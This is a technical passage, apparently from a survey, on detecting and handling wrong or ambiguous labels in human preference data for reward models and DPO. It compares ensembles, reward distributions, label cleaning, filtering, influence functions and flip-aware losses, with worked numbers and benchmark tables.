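|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Wrong label, not memorised | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
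| Wrong label, memorised by all | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Wrong label, seen and memorised by one | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

None of the measures can distinguish a wrong label that all members have memorised from a correct one. If no member has memorised the wrong label, the members still agree with each other, but their mean prediction contradicts the label. The members disagree only when some have memorised the wrong label and others haven't.

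Training members on separate data, as Formenti and colleagues did, makes this kind of memorisation visible. With five separate training sets, each label is used to train only one member, so the other four give held-out predictions for it, like those in confident learning. But each member learns from only a fifth of the data. Drawing each training set at random with replacement is a compromise: each member misses about 37% of the pairs, and with ten members only about 1% of the pairs appear in every training set. To check a label, a developer can average the predictions of the members that didn't train on it.

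Training ensemble members on separate data doesn't remove errors that many labels share. If annotators throughout the dataset overrate long answers, every member learns this preference, even from different examples. Members that start from the same language model may also miss the same errors, such as a wrong digit. In both cases, the members agree confidently and mutual information stays low, even though more varied data or a different starting model might correct their mistakes.

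### Why people disagree about a pair

Even a perfect measure of the models' ignorance wouldn't explain why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues attributed disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to ten causes, and a disagreement could have more than one.

| Type | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
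| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

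The last row is the most likely to include wrong labels, because one annotator may have missed a mistake that another noticed, but even careful annotators can disagree about how serious a mistake is. In the first row, neither annotator has to be wrong. For example, if a user asks the model to pretend to be a database server, one response might describe the server and another might display a command prompt, and both are reasonable ways to read the request.

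Ordinary reward models don't reliably give these split pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model was trained on HelpSteer2 ratings combined across annotators and predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for each response. The average difference between its ratings of the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. It was 1.22 for pairs with diverging preferences and 1.34 for those where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, which is closer to the figure for clear agreement than to the one for ties.

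The researchers then used a small predicted margin, which is equivalent to high entropy, as a sign that annotators were divided. For the Bradley-Terry models, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help. Two much larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. The models were confident about many ambiguous pairs, so a search for uncertain predictions would have missed them.

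Language model judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Halpern and colleagues' ensembles represented divided opinion by matching the annotators' vote shares. Zhang and colleagues instead trained single models to predict a distribution for each response. In their main version, each response has a normally distributed reward with its own mean and variance. The absolute difference between two rewards determines whether the annotator reports a tie (below 0.5), a slight preference (0.5 to 1.5) or a strong preference (above 1.5).

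This lets the model distinguish a near-tie from a controversial pair. Suppose the average difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties, with 31% of annotators strongly preferring each response. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

To find controversial pairs, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the absolute difference between the means, so that a low score meant likely disagreement. This gave an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version predicted the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and multiplied the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both versions clearly improved on ordinary reward models at detecting disagreement,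 and chose the preferred response with similar accuracy. But even at an AUROC of 0.648, the detector ranks a pair without strong disagreement above one with it about one time in three.

The detector also needs training data with several votes per pair. After training, it can estimate disagreement on new responses without further votes. Zhang and colleagues applied it to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and examined the 50 prompts with the highest scores. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused. Another eight were underspecified.

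*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PURM that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response's reward, and needs only ordinary labels with one winner per pair. The probability that the first response wins is the average of σ(z), where z is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². A larger variance moves this probability towards one half. The label for a single pair therefore can't distinguish a mean margin of 0.8 with no variance from a mean margin of about 1.3 with a standard deviation of 2, since both give a probability of about 69%.

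PURM measures a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other responses. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal and 0.61 if their means differ by 2. Unlike the standard deviation alone, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But the average includes responses to other prompts, and no training pair contains responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt therefore leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged but can change the overlap.

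As the researchers reversed more of the training labels, uncertainty on RewardBench rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preferences. Uncertainty was also higher on unfamiliar material, at 0.046 to 0.065 on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, compared with 0.031 on ordinary chat. Because it increases with both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs, it can't separate ambiguity from ignorance. Some of the increase with noisy labels would occur even if every standard deviation stayed the same, because random reversals bring the means closer together and make the distributions overlap more.

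Reward distributions also have an identification problem, meaning that different distributions can fit the same preferences equally well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for a model in which all the noise is normal:

P(response 1 is better) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with Khorasani and colleagues' noise scale q, doubling both the margin and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so even unlimited preference labels can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. PURM avoids this exact problem because σ has a fixed scale, and Zhang and colleagues' model avoids it because the boundaries for ties and strong preferences are fixed.

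Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. For each response, two extra labels record whether its quality is above each threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the lower and the higher threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 16% chance of passing the higher one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

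People rarely provide such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them from the scores of an existing reward model or a language-model judge. They trained models from Llama-3.2-3B on datasets with several votes per pair. Without anchors, the normal model did about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation weakened. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% to 80.4% after training on MultiPref and from 78.7% to 83.8% after training on HelpSteer3. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it rose only from 57.7% to 58.2% and from 60.3% to 61.4%, respectively. The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref did slightly better on PPE-P, at 59.3%.

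The anchors also give the model a strong external judge's score for each response, which none of the three baselines received. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from solving the identification problem. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same scores would help separate the two effects.

The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the preferences come from the same distribution of quality. A judge's scores may not vary the way people's opinions do. Applying two thresholds to one score per response can fix the model's scale, but the standard deviation the model learns may describe how hard the judge's score is to predict, not how much annotators disagree. Comparing the predicted standard deviations with the votes of a large panel would show which of the two they measure.

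## Removing, flipping or softening flagged labels

A developer who has flagged a label as suspect can remove the pair, flip the label, soften it to a target between 0 and 1, or pay for another opinion. The best choice depends on how often the flagged labels are wrong, and many flagged labels near the decision boundary are correct.

### Right flags and false flags

When the predicted margin is zero, a label moves the margin towards the response it marks as preferred, with a gradient of size 0.5. The table shows the gradient on a flagged pair after each treatment. Positive values favour the better response. Softening here lowers the target for the recorded winner from 1 to 0.6.

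| Treatment | Flag is right (wrong label) | Flag is false (correct label) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Soften to 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

If a share w of the flagged labels is wrong, the average gradient after flipping is w − 0.5, so flipping helps only if more than half of them are wrong. That is rarely the case near the boundary. With a flip probability of 30% and a predicted margin of 0.1, a label that contradicts the prediction is wrong 32% of the time. Flipping 100 such labels would correct 32 and make 68 correct ones wrong.

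Removal creates no new errors, but it discards the 68 correct labels along with the 32 wrong ones. The average gradient of all 100 was +0.18, so the labels carried some information about which responses were better. Removal may still help if the network would otherwise memorise the wrong labels.

Softening limits the damage from memorisation without discarding the pair. With a target of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, so training does not push the network beyond 60% confidence in a wrong label. But if a clear, correctly labelled pair is flagged by mistake, the soft target also pulls its margin down, for example from 3 towards 0.41. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the treatments on one scale by giving each comparison a reliability between 0 (a reversed label) and 1 (a trustworthy one). Other losses use an estimated flip probability in a similar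 way.

The earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs shows how the results change with the true margin. The errors in the predicted margins again have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer flags every label that contradicts the prediction.

| True margin | Wrong labels before | After flipping | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 189 of 508 (37%) |
| 1 | 807 of 3,000 (27%) | 476 of 3,000 (16%) | 128 of 1,973 (6%) |
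| 3 | 285 of 6,000 (5%) | 8 of 6,000 (0.1%) | 0 of 5,707 (0%) |

Flipping every label that contradicts the reward model amounts to letting the model label the data. On the closest pairs, the model chooses the worse response 42% of the time, almost as often as the annotators do. Removing those labels leaves a lower error rate but discards almost half of the closest pairs. The remaining labels all agree with the model, so a new model trained on them will tend to repeat its mistakes. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that flipping helped on the pairs with the most negative margins and that label smoothing made almost no difference on near-ties.

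All three treatments also hide real disagreement. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer response A on a group of pairs, and the detector flags every vote for B. Removing or flipping those votes leaves only votes for A. Softening each one to a 0.6 probability for B gives an average target of 76% for A, which is still above the 60% of annotators who prefer it.

### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, using a benchmark they call PrefCleanBench. For each method and dataset, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the cleaned pairs. The benchmark therefore scores tuned policies, not reward models. The methods choose pairs in five ways:

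- **LLM judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** Eight reward models trained on the same dataset predict the margin in favour of each label, and the method flags the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest average.
- **Vote:** Six public reward models compare the responses, and the method flags labels that all six, or more than half, contradict.
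- **Tags:** The method keeps 6,000 prompts with many topic tags (complexity) or with tags not yet in the selection (diversity), and ignores the preference labels.
- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD):** The method measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict a response, using either the preferred response alone or the gap between the two.

The table gives the average reward of the tuned model's answers, as scored by a seventh reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The percentage is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answer at least as good as the answer from the model trained on the original data.

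| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.77 (57.0%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 (68.0%) | 3.89 (68.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 (52.0%) | 4.11 (69.0%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
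| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63.0%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52.0%) |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63.0%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42.0%) |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Tags, complexity | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |
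| Tags, diversity | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71.0%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58.0%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53.0%) |
| IFD gap, remove | 5.82 (73.0%) | 3.99 (69.0%) | 7.11 (77.0%) | 6.75 (65.0%) |
| IFD gap, flip | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65.0%) | 5.23 (66.0%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, and it was the only method that did better than no cleaning on every one. Cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of the 52 cases.

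The win-tie rates look more favourable because ties count as successes. If a third of the comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the rate is 67% even though neither model is better. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a win-tie rate of at least 58%, but ten of them had a lower reward than the model trained on the original data.

Removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps gave a higher reward than no cleaning on three datasets, but Yeh and Li chose the share of pairs to remove separately for each one. No single share improved the reward on more than two datasets. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell steadily from 3.99 when they removed 10% of the pairs to 3.73 when they removed 40%.

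Removing flagged pairs gave a higher reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons that used the same flags. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. The responses were generic or invented, so flipping the label couldn't make the pair useful. Also, some flagged labels were correct.

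They suggest that a committee beats a single judge because pairs with two equally bad responses get mixed votes and are more likely to be removed. But if each judge chose at random on such pairs, the committee would remove fewer of them. A single judge would reject half of the labels, while a majority of six independent judges would reject only 34%.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are also hard to explain by label errors alone. Removing the pairs that all six models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, yet removing all pairs that a majority rejected, which include those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so some of these differences may come from unstable training.

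Using reward models both to clean the data and to judge the result creates another problem. The seventh model may share preferences with the six on the committee, such as a preference for long answers. Cleaning would then remove labels that contradict this preference and raise the policy's reward, whether or not the labels were wrong. The comparisons by GPT-4o give some independent support. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judgments, but they checked only 50 prompts from HH-RLHF.

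Across eight training algorithms, including DPO, majority removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. On four other starting models, it raised the reward in every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

A higher reward doesn't show that a method removed wrong labels. Selecting complex prompts doesn't use the labels, but it improved the reward on three datasets and had the highest win-tie rates on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Majority removal gained most on PKU-SafeRLHF, which had the lowest noise estimate in Pan and colleagues' analysis. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many errors each method found or how many of its flags were false.

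### Whether to discard close pairs

Some researchers leave out close pairs even when nothing suggests that a particular label is wrong. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted the pairs by absolute predicted margin and trained a new reward model on those with the largest margins. They then tuned a language model with the new reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses on 512 test prompts.

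| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large margins | Share kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The comparison slightly favours the subsets, because each of their scores is the best from several subset sizes on the same test. But gains of about 10 points on the two larger models are too big to explain that way.

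The labels on close pairs were also less reliable. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses in each of 512 training pairs 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest predicted margins, GPT-4 was unanimous on fewer than 40% and agreed with the original label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half and agreed with 83% of the labels. The remaining 17% may include wrong labels on clear pairs, which a filter based only on margin size would keep.

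Filtering did not make the reward models more accurate on the test set, but it raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the recorded label. This measure rises whenever a model that is usually right becomes more confident. A model that is 70% accurate scores 0.59 if all its margins are of size 1 and 0.68 if they are of size 3, with no change in its choices.

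Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for the filter is also doubtful. It compares the loss from a single label with the loss from the full vote shares. If the label matches the likelier winner and the predicted margin m equals the true one, the two losses differ by m·(1 − σ(m)). This difference is 0 at a margin of zero, 0.09 at 0.2, 0.27 at 1 and 0.14 at 3, so the closest pairs contribute the least. Lin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they average the two factors separately, although both depend on the margin.

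Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, select pairs by loss instead. They split the dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half and used it to measure the loss on the other half. They did this three times with different splits, averaged the losses and kept the pairs with the lowest averages. Unlike Lin and colleagues' filter, this one removes clear pairs that are mislabelled, because their loss is high. The table shows win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, with length-controlled rates in brackets.

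| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5% (15.1%) | 15.5% (18.2%) |
| All pairs, suspect labels flipped | 13.1% (15.4%) | 15.9% (19.1%) |
| All pairs, labels softened to 0.6 | 12.7% (15.2%) | 14.8% (17.7%) |
| Half with the lowest loss | 28.9% (27.1%) | 25.3% (24.9%) |

Gao and colleagues argue that the high-loss pairs are mostly too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss in a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, performance still declined during training on those pairs. This is evidence only against most of the labels being wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. Gao and colleagues also chose this dataset for its high quality, and high-loss pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which contains known label errors.

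Their evidence for difficulty comes from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The best share of Argilla-7k to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A larger model may learn finer distinctions. It may also be better at placing wrong labels at the end of the ranking, which would let it use more of the data before reaching them.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, keep the close pairs but train on them differently. They measure closeness by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two responses. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. Supervised fine-tuning on the other 7,387 pairs then teaches the model to imitate the preferred response without pushing it away from the rejected one. The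 table shows results for Llama-3-8B, judged by GPT-4.1, with Gao and colleagues' filter for comparison.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| DPO on low-loss pairs | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO was best on three of the four measures but clearly worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.5, which moved about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the raw AlpacaEval rate fell to 2.6%.

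Their results also weaken the case for discarding high-loss pairs. The filter nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled one, so much of its gain may come from longer answers. Gao and colleagues report that their method tends to favour longer responses. On the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pang and colleagues measured a raw win rate of 1.1% with the filter and 20.3% with ordinary DPO.

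The MixDPO results also don't show that labels on close pairs are informative. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the worse one does little harm, so supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response can work even when the label is wrong. Repeating the experiment with the rejected responses of the close pairs would show whether the label matters.

None of the three studies separates the effect of wrong labels from the effects of difficulty or weak signal. Under the logistic noise model, wrong labels and weak signal occur together, because so many labels on close pairs are wrong that they nearly cancel out the correct ones. To separate these effects, a developer could have a large panel correct the labels on close pairs, then train one reward model with the original labels, one with the corrected labels and one without those pairs. If the corrected pairs still did harm, wrong labels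 could not fully explain it.

DPO adds another possible cause, called likelihood displacement, in which training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. Reward models only score responses, so this can't happen to them, and supervised fine-tuning isn't available as a remedy. Of the three studies, only Lin and colleagues' trained separate reward models, and discarding close pairs did not improve the models' accuracy.

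### Influence functions

Instead of asking how uncertain a prediction is, a developer can ask whether a label makes the model worse. An influence function estimates how the loss on a small, trusted validation set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight:

influence of pair i = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the pair raises the validation loss and is a candidate for removal.

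In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested removing harmful training pairs on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-1B, used 100 validation pairs to score how harmful each training pair was, and retrained without the worst ones. Removing 10% raised test accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. To save computation, they left out the texts being summarized, so the model could not check whether a summary was accurate.

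A trusted validation set can reveal errors that annotators share, which ensemble disagreement can miss. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues flipped 6.6% of the labels in a sample of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to favour longer responses and, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. Their validation sets contained pairs in which the preferred response was short or free of flattery. Influence functions were better at detecting the flipped labels than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods.

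Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. Flipping all 100 labels would have raised the number of wrong labels from 47 to 53, so the flags would be more useful for choosing which pairs to relabel. The flags also depend on the validation set, since a set designed to reveal length bias may not reveal factual errors.

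### Learned weights and outside reliability signals

Removing a pair gives it a weight of 0, but a developer can also choose a weight between 0 and 1. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each pair from a small target dataset. All weights start at 1. The method trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the final loss on the target data, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It repeats this several times. Weights can't fall below 0, so the method can ignore a wrong label but can't reverse it.

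They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 155,000 comparisons by users of the Arena chatbot site, with science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. Weighting lowered the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicts 50% would score 0.693. In a comparison with methods that keep only the most useful pairs, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best competitor, TRAK, reached 0.619.

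The weights also reduced the harm from known bad data. Driss and colleagues mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. Training with equal weights could then raise the test loss, but learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. In another test, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones improved on the human labels alone only when the researchers weighted the data.

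Such a weight measures how useful a label is for the target rather than whether it is correct, so a correct label on a poem may get a low weight because it helps little with mathematics. The method also needs trusted comparisons, and the science and coding tests used 6,796 of them. Part of the lower loss may come from better calibration, because the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as on which response it scores higher.

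Signals from outside the model can also guide training. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that annotators' response times were not a useful sign of preference strength on MultiPref, though more informative signals did help.

Even an accurate measure of reliability may help little as a weight, because weighting a pair the same whichever response was chosen doesn't change which prediction minimizes the loss. If annotators choose the first response in 60% of a group of similar pairs, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 60%, whether each pair has a weight of 1 or 0.2. Such weights matter only when limited data or network capacity forces the model to fit some pairs less well in order to fit others better. Learned weights can do more because they may also depend on which response the annotator chose.

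In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) instead uses reliability to combine the verdicts of many judges into one probability. On RewardBench 2, a calibrated panel of 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%, because the developer can reverse its votes. The combined probability could serve as a soft label, but calibration needs pairs whose correct answers are known.

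### The cost of a second label

A new annotation doesn't rely on the reward model's predictions, but the new annotator can also be wrong. The table shows how many of the 1,812 labels that the developer flagged in the dataset of 10,000 pairs are wrong after each treatment. New annotations come from either an annotator as skilled as the original (β = 1) or a more careful one (β = 3).

| True margin | Flagged labels | Kept | Flipped | Replaced, β = 1 | Replaced, β = 3 |
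|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 492 | 261 | 231 | 221 | 174 |
| 1 | 1,027 | 679 | 348 | 276 | 49 |
| 3 | 293 | 285 | 8 | 14 | 0 |

Relabeling by an annotator of the original skill level takes 1,812 new annotations and leaves 511 errors, only 76 fewer than flipping, which needs no new annotations. Relabeling by the more careful annotator leaves 223 errors. Most of the improvement is at a margin of 1, where the reward model is still unreliable but a careful person can usually see the difference.

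A developer could instead choose pairs by entropy, get a second label for each, and get a third if the first two disagree. At the original skill level, correcting one wrong label this way takes about 61 annotations at a margin of 0.2, 15 at a margin of 1 and 27 at a margin of 3. Pairs at moderate margins are the better choice for correcting labels, because each new vote on the closest pairs is almost a coin toss.

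Measuring how people are divided on a pair takes far more labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an evenly split vote to within 10 percentage points takes 97 labels for 95% confidence and 34 for 75%. Training on soft labels doesn't require this precision for every pair, because the network can average over similar pairs. Even two votes that disagree give a target of one half, which keeps the network from becoming certain that either response is better.

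## Training with an estimated error probability for each comparison

Instead of deciding which labels to remove or flip, a developer can keep them all and build the chance of a mistake into the loss. The model then predicts which label a fallible annotator would record. If p is the predicted probability of the recorded winner, the loss is

−log((1 − ρ)·p + ρ·(1 − p))

The expression inside the logarithm is the noisy probability p′. In the close pair with a true margin of 0.4, a flip probability of 30% means that 54% of the labels favour the better response. With unlimited labels, ordinary training learns a margin of 0.16, while the corrected loss recovers 0.40, but only if the assumed flip probability ρ is right. Assuming 20% would give a margin of 0.26, and assuming 40% would give 0.83. If the assumed probability is above about 46%, no finite margin fits the labels.

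### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose that 60% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour the first response. It may be that 60% of careful annotators prefer it and nobody slips, which means a true margin of 0.41. Or 90% may prefer it, a true margin of 2.2, with slips reversing 37.5% of the choices. Collecting more labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish these cases. With a drift penalty of weight λ = 1, the first margin multiplies the policy's odds in favour of the better response by 1.5, and the second multiplies them by 9.

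Even labels on every possible pair may not settle the question. In the table, slips become rarer as the true margin grows.

| True margin | Flip probability | Labels for the better response | Margin that gives the same share without slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 55.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 23.5% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19.7% | 73.1% | 1 |
| 3 | 14.9% | 81.8% | 1.5 |

Annotators who never slip would produce exactly these labels if every reward were half as large. Halving all the rewards keeps them consistent with one another, so comparisons with a third response can't show which explanation is right. Both explanations rank all responses the same way and differ only in the size of the margins.

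The flip probability ρ is hardest to estimate near the decision boundary, where margin-dependent noise is most frequent. This is true even for someone who knows the true preferences, because at a true margin of zero half of the labels favour each response whatever ρ is. Estimating a flip probability of 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 106 labels at a true margin of 3 and about 10,000 at a margin of 0.2.

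### Assumptions that break the tie

If the flip probability ρ is at most 20% and 60% of the labels favor the first response, then between 60% and 67% of careful annotators prefer it, which rules out 90%. The bounded-noise method of Cheng, Liu and colleagues uses such a limit to select examples whose labels must agree with the best possible prediction on clean data. Berthon and colleagues object that the method handles only two classes and was tested only on small datasets. Preferences need only two classes. A bigger drawback is that the method can seldom select close pairs, as the earlier example with a 30% limit showed.

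Berthon and colleagues start from confidence scores, which give the probability that each assigned label is correct. In the 60% example, suppose that 93.75% of labels for the first response are correct, but only 15.6% of labels for the second are. The share of careful annotators who prefer the first response is then 0.6 × 0.9375 + 0.4 × 0.844, or 90%. One score alone can fit two flip probabilities. Here, both 10% and 37.5% would make 93.75% of labels for the first response correct.

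Their method first trains an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels to estimate the probability of each noisy label. The method then multiplies an example's confidence score by the ratio of this probability to the current estimate of the true label's probability. In the example, 0.9375 × 0.6 / 0.9 gives 0.625, the chance that an annotator correctly records a preference for the first response. The method trains a second classifier for one pass with these corrections, updates the ratios and repeats.

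They tested it on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with automatic labels, about 50,000 of which also have checked labels. It reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best competitor and 60.6% for a correction that uses the same flip rates for every image. The confidence scores came from a classifier trained on checked labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra clean data.

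Known features of a comparison help estimate its flip probability if that probability depends on something other than the margin. For example, if long texts tire annotators, the developer can measure the error rate on clear pairs with long responses and apply it to close pairs of the same length. This fails when the flip probability depends on the margin, because clear pairs have larger margins than close ones.

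Clean labels are the most direct solution. A hundred careful judgments would easily distinguish a true preference rate of 60% from one of 90%. A developer can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar responses have similar rewards, and pool labels from neighbouring examples. Pooling doesn't help if the neighbours have the same flip probability, because their labels show the same 60%.

### FA-DPO estimates flips from features of the pair

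Xu and colleagues call their method Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO). It uses the corrected loss above, with ρ from a logistic regression on six features of each pair:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference in length
- the average log-probability that the language model gives the responses and the difference between them
- the average implicit reward and the absolute predicted margin

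Training begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, so that the policy learns general patterns before it is used to judge the labels. The method then alternates between updating the regression for a few batches with the policy fixed and updating the policy with the regression fixed. In a test with 20% flipped labels, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

The next table shows how strongly a label pulls on the predicted margin at different flip probabilities.

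| Predicted margin in favour of the label | ρ = 0 | ρ = 2% | ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

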